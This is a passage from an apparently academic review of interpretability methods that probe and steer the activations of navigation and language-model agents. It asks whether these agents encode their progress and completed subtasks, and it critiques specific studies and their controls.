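The simplest explanation for a failed edit is that the agent doesn't use the information, but there are several others, including timing. If a researcher edits the lap count when the agent is halfway round the ring, the edit should have no immediate effect, so the researcher has to follow the agent to the door.

The edit may also point in the wrong direction. In the two-channel example, raising the probe's reading by 1 means adding (0.5, −0.5). But when the signal itself rises by 1, the first channel rises by 1 and the second stays the same. The edit therefore looks to the network like a rise in the signal together with a fall of 0.5 in the distractor. If the next layer reads only the first channel, it receives half the intended change. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weights of a good probe have two jobs, picking up the signal and cancelling noise,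 and so do not show where the signal is. They give a formula for the direction in which the activations actually vary with the probe's output:

a = Σₓ w / σ²

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, and σ² is the variance of the probe's output. In the example, if signal and distractor are independent, a = (1, 0). Researchers can steer along this direction with z' = z + (target − current) a, which gives the same probe output. But a includes everything that normally changes with the signal. If agents usually touch the switch late, an edit along a may also change their record of elapsed time.

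Even an edit in the right direction may not reach the part of the network that chooses the action, because a later layer may get the same information from the camera image, another token or a second copy in the hidden state. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the edited activation may have contained it too. Reading progress again in later layers and at later steps helps check whether the edit carried through. If the reading there has not changed, as when Bhardwaj and colleagues failed to steer a robot-arm policy, the experiment has not tested how the agent would act on a different value.

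The Sokoban results show how much the choice of layer can matter. In levels that the agent could not solve without waiting, the researchers edited either the agent's planned path, to make it step into the corridor, or the planned route of the blocking box, to make the agent push it aside. In the second layer, the path edit worked well but the box edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit was much more successful than the path edit. A researcher who had tried only the box edit in the second layer might have concluded that the agent ignored its plans for boxes.

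Finally, an edit may give the agent an internal state that never occurs in normal operation. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models moved activations away from their natural range. In Sokoban, weak edits had too little effect, but very strong ones also failed, probably because they moved activations out of the agent's natural range. Editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong.

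Some edits create unnatural combinations at any strength. In the ordinary corridor runs, an agent in cell 3 that has just moved left has never touched the switch. Setting its switch record to "done" creates a memory that no real episode produces, so the agent's reaction may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Editing the matched pair at t = 11 is safer, because both values of the record occur there with the same view and last action.

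### Checking a change in behaviour

Unnatural states can also make a test succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues note that some departures from the natural range are harmless because the later computation ignores them, while others activate pathways the network does not normally use. Such a pathway could produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is hard to rule out because nobody knows in advance which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason. Researchers can at least check whether edited activations lie farther from natural ones than natural ones lie from one another.

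A control with random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have had. It should include several directions, because their effects can vary widely. In the Sokoban study, random edits to the agent's path in the third layer succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five vectors. The network may also make little use of random directions, so the direction of a probe for something unrelated, such as wall colour, is a useful second control.

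Neither control would detect a direction that represents "go right" rather than the switch. A probe could learn such a direction because the last action predicts the switch so well in the corridor runs. Shifting the activations along this direction might then send the agent to cell 10 without changing any record of the switch. The researcher can test this in a mirrored corridor, with the switch at cell 10 and the goal at cell 0, provided that the agent can also solve that version. If the direction does represent the switch, the same edit should make the agent go left.

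The agent must also remain competent after the edit. Turning right once is weak evidence if the agent then walks into a wall or wanders. Bush and colleagues required their agent to finish the whole puzzle by the new route, and the corridor allows a similar test. After an edit that removes the record of the switch, the agent should walk back to cell 0, touch the switch again and then go to cell 10. This requires it to act on the edited record and then update it correctly.

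## What reward-trained navigators encode about distance and place

Researchers who probe reward-trained navigators have mostly looked for position and distance rather than completed subtasks. These agents usually have one goal per episode, so the remaining distance may be the only progress to record. But position and distance are often among an agent's inputs or visible in its current view, so a probe can find them even in an agent that stores nothing from earlier steps.

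### Position in a maze

An early study, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), trained agents to move through 3D mazes using camera images. They earned 10 points for reaching a goal and one or two for pieces of fruit. After each success, the agent reappeared elsewhere in the maze and had to find the same goal again until time ran out. The researchers divided each maze into cells and trained a linear probe to identify the agent's cell from its activations. The table shows the probe's accuracy for the highest-scoring agent of each design.

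| Maze | Cells | No memory | One recurrent layer | Two recurrent layers, extra inputs, depth training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 135 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, new goal each episode | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, new goal each episode | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |

In the small maze with a fixed goal, a probe could locate the agent without memory 64.3% of the time, even though that agent chose its actions from the current image alone. The researchers suggest that its vision network had memorised the maze, whose layout never changed. When the goal moved between episodes, adding a single recurrent layer hardly improved the probe's accuracy. The third design did much better, but memory may explain only part of its advantage, because it also received its velocity, last action and last reward, and learned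 to predict depth through an extra output.

Other results do suggest that the agent uses memory. The probe's position estimates became uncertain whenever this agent reappeared in a new place, then more confident as the agent looked around. In the small maze with changing goals, the agent took 14.0 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time and 7.1 seconds for each later visit, so it remembered where the goal was. In the plotted episodes, the value estimate also rose as the agent approached the goal, as expected when most of the reward comes at the end. An agent could estimate the remaining distance from its own position and the goal's, but the probes tested only for its own position.

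### Distance from the start

Dwivedi and colleagues came closer to testing for progress in 2022, when they used a set of probing tools called iSEE to probe for the agent's distance from its starting point, among other quantities. Their agents worked in single simulated rooms. For both PointNav and ObjectNav, they trained one agent with a fixed, pretrained vision network and another with a vision network trained from scratch, and compared each with an untrained version. They probed the trained agents just after 50 million steps, when the PointNav agents succeeded in 92.5% and 87.8% of episodes and the ObjectNav agents in 45.8% and 12.4%.

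Dwivedi and colleagues trained the boosted trees on the 59 human-steered routes and tested them on 42 more in other rooms. The routes averaged 470 to 480 steps. The trees could predict the distance from the start using the activations of trained PointNav agents, but not those of untrained agents that received the same inputs. Prediction also failed for the trained agents when the researchers replaced the distance and angle to the target with random noise. For the ObjectNav agents, which never receive coordinates, prediction was only slightly better than for untrained networks, and the researchers conclude that these agents had not learned this distance.

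They interpret the PointNav result as evidence that the agents encode their progress towards the target. But distance from the start is generally a poor measure of progress. In the corridor task, this distance is 5 at the switch, 0 when the agent returns to cell 5, and 5 again at the goal. The measure is more useful when an agent walks straight to a single goal. If r is the distance from the start and d the distance to the goal, their sum stays constant on a straight route, and r/(r + d) is the share of the route covered. But an agent that can wander may be in a dead end 3 metres from the start and 4 metres from the goal, and the formula still gives 3/7.

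PointNav agents also receive most of what they need to calculate r. Let d₀ be the distance to the target at the start, and α the angle at the target between the starting point and the agent. Then

r² = d₀² + d² − 2d₀d cos α

The agent receives the current distance, d, at every step, so it only has to remember its first reading and keep track of how far it has turned. The untrained networks do not do this, so training added something, though possibly only a record of the agent's displacement.

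The individual units make the result harder to interpret. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the units by Shapley value, the average change in the trees' prediction when a unit is added to a set of other units. In the PointNav agent that learned to see from scratch, the top unit for distance from the start hardly varied. Its variance was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, or a standard deviation of about 0.00007.

Decision trees can exploit tiny differences in a unit's value, although a perfectly constant unit could not help them distinguish one moment from another. The agent's output layer multiplies each value by a weight, so such small changes would probably have little effect on its actions. A slow drift of this size could also indicate how many steps have passed, and the study has no baseline that predicts distance from the step number. Dwivedi and colleagues had expected the top unit to follow the agent's progress.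 They suggest that the trees combined it with units that encode the distance to the target, one of which ranked eleventh for distance from the start.

They also tested whether the agent needed these units by fixing each unit at its average value. Fixing the top 50 units for distance from the start reduced success almost to zero, and episodes ran to the limit of 500 steps. Fixing 50 random units had almost no effect. But six of the top 50 were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and fixing only those six also caused a drastic drop. An agent without information about its distance to the target is unlikely to reach it, so the collapse is not evidence that the agent uses its distance from the start. Fixing only the other 44 units would have been a better test, but the paper does not report doing this.

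The agent also depended on information that the researchers had not probed for. When they removed half of the units that seemed irrelevant to every quantity they had found in the agent, its success rate fell from 87.9% to 57.8%.

The more successful ObjectNav agent encoded whether its target was visible, whether the space ahead was free and whether it had been in a place before. Its record of visited places is arguably closer to progress than distance from the start is, because progress in a search depends on which places the agent has already ruled out. The trees predicted earlier visits better from this agent than from untrained networks, and their predictions improved as it trained. But later in an episode, an agent is more likely to be in a place it has already visited, so this result also needs a comparison with elapsed time.

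### What blind agents remember

The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* had no camera. Their inputs were the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, their previous action and a signal for the last half metre before the goal. They could detect a wall only when a step forward did not move them as expected. After about two billion training steps in 483 virtual scenes, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in 18 new scenes. Their routes were roughly 63% as efficient as the shortest routes.

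A blind agent can calculate its straight-line distance to the goal from its current inputs, but the length of the walkable route depends on walls it cannot see. The reward gave it a reason to estimate that length. Each step earned the decrease in shortest-path distance minus a penalty of 0.001, and stopping at the goal earned 2.5. If the shortest remaining route has length L and the agent will succeed after n more steps, its value without discounting is about

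V = L + 2.5 − 0.001n

This value falls as the agent approaches the goal, whereas the value in the 2016 mazes rose. The training discount factor of 0.99 makes the relationship less exact. The agent's recurrent network also had to support the value estimate, so training favoured information about the remaining route. The study did not probe for L, but it did probe for obstacle information that the agent could use to estimate L. A linear probe could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy using just ten of the agent's 3,072 memory values.

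To find out how far back this memory reached, the researchers rebuilt it at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which it travelled 89 metres on average. Cutting off an agent's memory puts it in an unfamiliar situation, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. These agents did better for the same k, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

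When a second agent repeated the trip with the first agent's final memory, its routes were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest ones. That was about 13 points better than when it started with an empty memory or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same route. It did equally well on the return trip, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. The first agent's memory must therefore have contained useful information about the building. However, the second agent was trained to read that memory, so its success doesn't show that the first agent used all of this information.

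Another network could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the agent's final memory. Predicted and actual free space overlapped by 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones, measured as a share of the area covered by either.

For agents with a depth camera, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on the same measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, so the findings about blind agents may not apply to the many navigators with cameras.

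### Forgotten detours

The blind agents remembered some parts of their trips better than others. The researchers trained decoders to estimate where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from an unrelated episode. The decoders did worse on excursions, which the study defines as stretches of a route that roughly form a loop. In 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% had at least one excursion, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps. The researchers conclude that the agents forget their detours and keep what is relevant to reaching the goal.

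Some of the difference could come from the decoders. A decoder can use a trip's approximate start and the agent's current position to estimate the points in between, and those estimates will be better for a direct route than for a loop. The study also divides each error by the distance between the two positions, which can make errors on a loop look larger. But the second agents provide separate evidence. By the study's measure, they cut out more than twice as much of the first agent's excursions with a trained agent's memory as with an empty or untrained one.

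If the agents do forget detours, they probably don't keep a full log of the trip from which they could work out their progress. They could still estimate the remaining route, which doesn't depend on earlier detours, or count their steps, since an agent can count the steps of a detour without remembering where it went.

The reward probably determines what an agent can forget without performing worse. In the corridor task, the trip from cell 5 to the switch and back is also a loop, so it would count as an excursion under the study's definition. An agent that kept no record of the trip would go back to the switch. Training on the corridor task therefore rewards remembering such a trip, which training with a single goal does not. For this reason, the finding that blind agents forget excursions is weak evidence about agents with several subgoals.

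The decoders also show a limit on how well an agent can estimate its progress. From the agent's memory, they predicted its position ten steps ahead better than chance, but they made large errors over longer periods when it was about to turn back. The researchers point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not enter a dead end if it could predict having to turn back. The agent therefore probably underestimates the remaining route at such moments. A probe trained on the true remaining distance could make large errors there even if the agent keeps a careful estimate.

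### A real robot and a simulated drone

In 2025, Janny and colleagues trained a controller for a fast-moving robot in a simulator that imitated the robot's real acceleration and response time, and then recorded 262 episodes with the robot in a real building. The agent succeeded in 92.5% of real test episodes, compared with 10% for an agent trained with instant changes of speed. In simulation, it coped well with changes in the robot's motion but was sensitive to errors in its position readings. Janny and colleagues conclude that the agent predicts its movement with a learned model and corrects the prediction with its sensors. They also report that its memory contains information about the building's layout and the area it has explored.

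Finding the goal's distance and direction with a probe is less of a discovery in this robot, because the researchers trained its hidden state to contain them. The robot receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point. During training, an extra linear output had to use the hidden state to predict where the goal was relative to the robot's current position, and the simulator supplied the correct answers.

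In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. The drone repeatedly observed its destination for five steps and then went 40 steps without observing it, and it received only intermittent updates about the traffic. With three other aircraft, the success rate of an agent without memory levelled off at about 10%. The recurrent agent's success rate exceeded 75% at every stage of training, which went up to ten other aircraft.

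Linear probes on the drone agent's hidden state of 64 numbers, tested on new episodes, predicted the drone's current position with scores of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Probes also predicted the drone's past position and its past distance from the nearest aircraft, scoring 0.72 to 0.84 for ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. Conrad and colleagues attribute this decline to memory that fades gradually.

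The position scores need a baseline, however. The drone's inputs include its distances from the edges of the square in which it flies, which largely give away its current position. The square is 20 metres wide, and the drone moves at most 1.5 metres in ten steps and 4.5 metres in 30. If its positions were spread evenly over the square, simply guessing that it had not moved would score

1 − (1.5²/2)/(20²/12) = 0.97

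for ten steps and 0.70 for 30. Real flights may be less evenly spread, which would lower these figures, but an agent could still achieve high scores for past positions with little memory of them.

Intervening on the memory provides better evidence that the agent uses it. Conrad and colleagues let another controller steer the drone for 20 steps, then copied the agent's resulting memory into a matched flight without the interruption. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%. In flights with an interruption, erasing the memory when the agent regained control also led to more collisions. Both experiments change the whole memory, so they do not show whether the agent was using information about its destination, the traffic or something else.

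### Loops in recurrent memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that repeat a task and keep their memory between attempts. In one task, the agent had to cross a maze of 10 by 10 cells while seeing only the 3 by 3 area around it. Once it settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop that repeated from one attempt to the next. After a small disturbance, trained networks returned to their loop, but in untrained networks the disturbance grew. The same pattern appeared in several video games, with different types of recurrent network and two training methods.

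If the hidden state goes around such a loop once per attempt, its position on the loop (the phase) would indicate how much of the route the agent has covered. Li and colleagues did not test this. They averaged the activation over each loop, which removes the phase, and compared these averages with whole routes. Similar routes had similar averages, and the relationship was much weaker for a random network that produced the same actions.

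They also tested whether the agents used this information. They set the hidden-state components most closely related to the route to their values from a suitable loop, and randomised the rest. The agent then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the route-related components removed this advantage. This is good evidence that the agent uses its memory of which route to take, but it does not show whether the agent represents how far along that route it is.

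The agent takes the same steps on every attempt, so the phase could follow either elapsed time or progress. Pausing the agent halfway through the maze would help separate the two, but if the phase stopped advancing, that might only reflect the unchanged view.

### When distance is enough

If an agent only has to reach one place, progress may simply be the length of the remaining route. An agent that encodes this length would then represent progress as fully as its task allows, even if it did not encode how long it had been walking or where it had been. Studies of navigators give good evidence that position and straight-line distance can be decoded, but the agents often receive these as inputs. The evidence that blind agents also store the locations of walls in memory is stronger, because they must infer these locations from their own movements.

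A direct test would probe for the length of the remaining route in places where it differs greatly from the straight-line distance. Suppose an agent is one metre from its goal, but a wall separates them and the route through the only door is 12 metres long. If the agent has already explored that route, a probe that reads its progress should predict about 12 metres, while one that reads only the goal's coordinates would predict one. Moving the door would change the route length without changing the agent's position or its straight-line distance to the goal.

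Even a perfect result on this test would not show how the agent handles a task like the corridor, where the length of the remaining route also depends on whether the agent has touched the switch.

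## Whether agents track which subtasks are done

In a task with several subtasks, an agent's activations may represent the subtask it is working on, the one that comes next, or the set it has completed. Only the completed set is a record of what the agent has done. Most studies have probed for the current or next subtask, and in many tasks these correlate so closely with the completed set that a probe cannot distinguish them.

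### Current, next and completed subtasks

Suppose an agent always fetches three objects, A, B and C, in that order.

| Stage | Completed | Current | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A and B | C | none |

Every column has a different entry at each stage, so any one column determines the other two. If the agent's activations encode only the current subtask, a probe for "A is done" can still be right every time by outputting yes whenever the current subtask is B or C. Testing on more episodes with the same subtask order will not reveal the mistake.

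Varying the order does reveal it. Three objects have six possible orders, which gives 18 stages, and A is done at 6 of them. The table shows how well the best possible predictor can tell whether A is done using only the information in the left column.

| Information used | Correct out of 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "not done") | 12 | 67% |
| Current subtask | 12 | 67% |
| Next subtask | 14 | 78% |
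| Number of subtasks done | 14 | 78% |
| Current and next subtask | 16 | 89% |
| Completed set | 18 | 100% |

Predicting from the current subtask is now no more accurate than always guessing "not done". But a probe can still reach 89% accuracy if the agent encodes its current and next subtasks. The only uncertain cases are those like B followed by C, where the agent may be starting the order B, C, A or may have already fetched A. Researchers who vary the order therefore still need to compare their probe with these predictors, or test it on matched pairs that differ only in which subtasks are complete.

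Repeated subtasks also help distinguish completed subtasks from the current one. If the agent does A, then B, then A again, A is both completed and current during the last subtask, so a probe for completion and a probe for the current subtask should both detect it. Failed attempts help too, because if the agent reaches for A, misses and moves on to B, its current subtask is B but A is not done.

### Coloured cells in varying orders

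The gridworld in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* is a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. In the training demonstrations, an expert visits six cells in a required order, which varies, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The transformer learns to predict the expert's moves. At each step it receives the layout and the expert's position, but not the required order or a list of the cells already visited.

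The researchers grouped the colours into four pairs, 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7, and treated each pair as one subgoal. Each of the 16 training tasks has three pairs, such as 0-1-4-5-2-3. Each pair comes first in four tasks, second in four and third in four, so if the tasks are equally common, a guess based only on the step number is right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the linear probes rose from 30% to about 50% midway through the network, which means they detected more than elapsed time.

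However, they may have found a record of the past instead of the current subgoal. Colour 0 always leads to colour 1, so once the expert has touched 0, the current pair is certain. After each complete pair, only two of the other three pairs ever follow, and they do so equally often. A predictor that remembers only the last coloured cell is therefore right 25% of the time on the way to the first cell, 50% on the way to the third and fifth, and 100% on the way to the second, fourth and sixth. If these walks are equally long on average, its overall accuracy is

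(25 + 100 + 50 + 100 + 50 + 100)/6 = 71%

The probes scored well below this. An imperfect memory of the last cell would be enough to explain their accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the network had inferred where the expert was heading. The probes' confidence in the correct subgoal also rose over time, but this fits both explanations, because the expert's direction of movement and the first colour of a pair both reveal which pair it is.

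The same tasks would allow a cleaner test of completion. The pair 4-5 comes second in four of them, twice after 0-1 and twice after 6-7. The third pair is also balanced, since it is 0-1 once and 2-3 once in each group. So while the expert is visiting 4-5 in these tasks, the current subgoal, the next subgoal and the number completed give no clue to which pair the expert visited first. A probe could identify the first pair only from a record of the past.

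The researchers also tested whether they could control the network's subgoal. For each pair, they trained a controller, a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer to e + Ue, without changing the network's weights. They then ran the network on a task with 12 visits, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, and switched on the controllers in that order. None of this task's transitions between pairs occurs in the training tasks. For instance, 2-3 never follows 0-1 in training.

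The network completed this task at a high rate when the controllers acted near its middle layer, and less often when they acted elsewhere. The probes could also read the subgoal from much later layers, so a layer where a subgoal is easy to decode may be a poor place to change it. The network's success on new orders is good evidence that it can pursue each subgoal separately. But the researchers trained the controllers to produce this behaviour, so the controllers may have added a signal that the network does not normally use.

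The test also did not require the network to remember which subgoals it had completed. The researchers used the true labels to switch controllers, so the network didn't have to detect that it had finished a pair or choose the next one.

In a later experiment, a small recurrent policy chose the controllers, and a learned switch used the network's activations to decide when to move on. This system learned the 12-visit task from a single reward at the end, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same network failed to learn it in a million episodes. A version that chose a new controller at every step also failed. The switch must therefore have had good information about when each subgoal ended. But the network's current input already shows when the agent reaches a coloured cell. The policy that chose the next subgoal also had its own memory and only had to learn one order, so the transformer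 itself may have stored nothing about the completed pairs.

Control was weaker in a harder version of the task, in which a simulated four-legged robot moved between coloured cells. Inserting a learned code for "go to blue" partway through a walk raised the share of runs in which the robot reached the blue cell from 23% to 36%.

### Reward-trained agents with several goals

Agents that learn from reward have given similarly ambiguous results. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for achievements. In one experiment, linear probes on a transformer agent with about 5 million weights accurately predicted the next achievement it would earn and the next item it would gather or make. But linear probes on the raw observations did just as well, because the view and the inventory often make the next useful step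 obvious. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

This is a clear negative result for the next achievement, at least with linear probes, but it doesn't show whether the agent remembers past ones. The game rewards each achievement only the first time in an episode, so an agent would benefit from remembering which ones it has earned. The inventory is an incomplete record of these because the agent uses up materials. A better test would probe for an achievement no longer visible in the inventory or the view.

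Changing the agent's weights worked better than changing its activations. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent for new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make it perform about as well as the retrained copies. These weights influence what the agent prefers to do, but they stay fixed during an episode, so they cannot record that it has just completed a subtask.

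In the maze game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, then red) to open the locks on the way to a gem. In an agent built from a convolutional network, which processes images, a linear probe on a middle layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. Since the order never changes, you can tell from the current target which keys the agent has collected, so this score has the same ambiguity as the A, B, C example.

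In one part of a late layer of the network, activations were strongly negative over the areas that the agent still had to visit, and returned towards zero around each object after the agent collected it. The average activation in this part rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode, which resembles a progress signal. Because the network has no recurrent memory and computes these activations from the image, they are better described as a map of what remains to be done than as a memory of what the agent has done.

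Interventions support this description. In a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, setting the activations for some areas to zero made the agent avoid them, whichever object was there.

Another intervention added the same constant to all activations in a layer. Without this change, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to a late layer made it go to the green key in 94% of trials. This could be because the higher activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent already has the blue key. If so, lowering the activations should have kept the agent going to the blue key, but lowering them sent it to the red key in up to 52% of trials. The overall activation level is therefore not a simple measure of progress. Most of these results come from one saved version of one network, so other agents may solve the same task differently.

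### Finite-state machines and goal progress in mice

Researchers can also look for a record of completed subtasks without choosing a label in advance. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, compressed the hidden states and observations of recurrent agents into small sets of discrete codes. They extracted a finite-state machine from the transitions between these codes. Such a machine is a list of memory states with rules for choosing an action and moving to another state. A machine with three memory states and ten types of observation played the video game Pong perfectly.

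In the corridor task, a machine that observes only the cell number needs two memory states, one for before the agent has touched the switch and one for after. The machine moves from the first state to the second when the agent enters cell 0, and stays there. If a machine extracted from a trained agent had this structure, it would show that the agent has a completion record, without anyone having trained a probe to find one. A task in which the agent must fetch A, B and C in any order could require as many as eight memory states, one for each possible set of objects already fetched.

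A machine whose states only count steps could also solve the corridor, so the researcher still has to work out what the states represent, for example by pausing the agent.

*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby et al., 2024) describes another way to represent progress through a sequence of goals. Mice learned to visit four goal locations in a repeating sequence, with new locations in each task. Most neurons in the medial frontal cortex responded to how far the mouse had come towards its next goal. For example, a neuron might be most active halfway there, whatever the distance. Some of these neurons were active at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, so together they could retain a memory of the sequence without explicitly encoding progress through all of it.

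If an artificial agent had only a signal for progress within its current subtask, a probe could predict that progress accurately but not how many subtasks the agent had finished. The signal would be the same halfway to the first goal as halfway to the third. Researchers should therefore probe separately for progress within the current subtask and for the set of completed subtasks.

### Keys and doors in a text maze

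Language-model agents can do very well on ordered subtasks without remembering any of them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in mazes where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. That share was similar at each stage, at 98.6% on the way to the key and 99.2% on the way to the door and to the goal.

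At every step, however, the prompt contained the whole maze and a line stating whether the agent was carrying the key. Once the agent opened the door, the door disappeared from the maze. The model could therefore choose each move from the current prompt alone, as the corridor agent could if a light above the switch were visible from every cell.

The model also went after keys it didn't need. In mazes without a door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. However, only 2.8% of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would bring it closer to the key by chance. A clearer result comes from mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and succeeded in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. The researchers suggest that the model may have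 learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

This attraction matters for probing because a probe trained to detect that the agent is fetching a key may only detect that the maze contains one. Mazes with a useless key would be a good control, because the key is there but fetching it is not a subtask.

The study's probes used mazes with a single goal, so they did not test for a record of the key. Given the model's activations and a cell's coordinates, a small neural network correctly predicted the contents of that cell about 70% of the time, while a linear probe did much worse. Even in the largest mazes, the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were less than two cells off on average. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The model could still look up the maze in its prompt, so this drop does not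 mean that it had lost the information.

Probes also found some information about how much of the route remained. Linear probes predicted the distance to the goal with an R² of 0.42 before the reasoning and 0.47 after it, and were typically wrong by about three steps. The study's probes for future moves rarely recovered a detailed plan. The best of them predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

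The researchers also compared the model's mistakes with the maps they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, although an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. The same method could help explain failures in the key task. If an agent without the key walks to the locked door, a completion probe could suggest whether the agent wrongly registers the key as collected, or correctly registers it as missing but doesn't use that information.

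Activation patching gave little evidence that any single layer controlled the choice of move. The researchers moved the agent or the goal to create a second version of each maze, then copied activations from one version to the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once always did.

The model had much more trouble when it had to remember where it had been. In mazes with hidden areas, it backtracked unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends, even though its prompt included the history of its moves. Its written reasoning almost never discussed its past actions. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, made the same mistakes. Newer models may do better, but these failures show why perfect success in the key task is weak evidence that a model tracks what it has done.

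### Asking a model what it has done

Researchers can also ask a language model about its progress on a task. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) did this with 17 fast systems that choose an action from a list without writing out their reasoning, and with GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. Some of the tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks.

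The researchers asked roughly 26 questions about each of 644 moments from ALFWorld episodes. The questions covered whether the object in the agent's hand had been cleaned, heated or cooled, how many objects were already in place, and which containers the agent had not yet visited. The researchers also asked for the next sub-goal, such as searching for an object, taking it or going to an appliance, which corresponds to the current subtask. In a separate request about the same moment, they asked the system to choose an action. Most of the systems in this test had the full history for every request, but not their own answers to the other questions.

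A system called JEV made no mistakes about the held object or the number of objects in place, and answered 99.7% of the questions about visited containers correctly. It named the next sub-goal correctly only 66.8% of the time and chose a correct action in 71.6% of cases. For 41% of its 183 wrong actions, it had answered all the factual questions correctly but named the wrong sub-goal. For another 37%, it had answered everything correctly, including the sub-goal.

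The researchers then added correct information to the request for an action. The last three columns of the table show by how many percentage points this raised the share of correct actions.

| System | Sub-goal correct | Action correct | Facts added | Sub-goal added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 66.8% | 71.6% | +5.3 | +16.3 | +21.3 |
| Clef-27B | 89.1% | 80.6% | +0.9 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
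| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0% | 78.3% | +5.7 | +6.1 | +9.6 |
| GPT-6.1 | 35.2% | 95.3% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Being told the sub-goal helped JEV about three times as much as being told the facts, so knowing what had been done was not its main difficulty. This difference does not hold for every system. Facts could even do harm when the agent had seen one object it needed but not another, because a list of facts that included unvisited containers prompted some systems to search instead of fetching the first object. In these cases, Gemma-4-31B's share of correct actions fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

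A probe reads the activations that the model computes while choosing an action, whereas a question adds new text, and the model may work out the answer only because it was asked. For example, if the history contains a line about the agent cleaning a mug, the model can use that line to answer whether the mug is clean, even if the line did not affect its choice of action. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can obtain the information, but not that it had represented the information beforehand or used it to act.

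Asking an agent which subtasks are done requires no access to activations and no training on completion labels, so there is no probe that could learn the task by itself. But it works only for agents that can answer questions, which rules out most of the recurrent navigators.

An agent can name the wrong sub-goal and still act correctly. GPT-6.1 named the expected sub-goal in only 35.2% of cases but chose a correct action in 95.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that its decisions do not depend on the sub-goal as they labeled it. A probe for the current subtask could also fail if the agent divides the task differently from the researchers.

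The researchers changed the history to test whether the systems used it. On a set of ALFWorld cases that depend on earlier observations, removing the history reduced JEV's share of correct actions from 87.2% to 13.7%. Another test edited only the last observation so that a different action became correct. JEV changed its action in 71% of these cases, and three other systems did so in 91% to 96%. When an edit was irrelevant, these systems usually kept their original action. Their choices therefore depended on what had happened in the episode, though these edits did not specifically test whether the systems tracked completed subtasks.

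The ALFWorld questions may have missed something the systems needed to choose correctly, so the researchers wrote 1,200 further cases, set in either a household or customer service, in which four facts and a list of rules fully determined the right action. JEV answered questions about these facts almost perfectly, and when it received only the facts and rules, it always chose correctly. With the full history instead of the list of facts, it was right only 79.1% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 96.8%, so it had often failed to use information it could report correctly when asked.

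## Agents that follow written instructions

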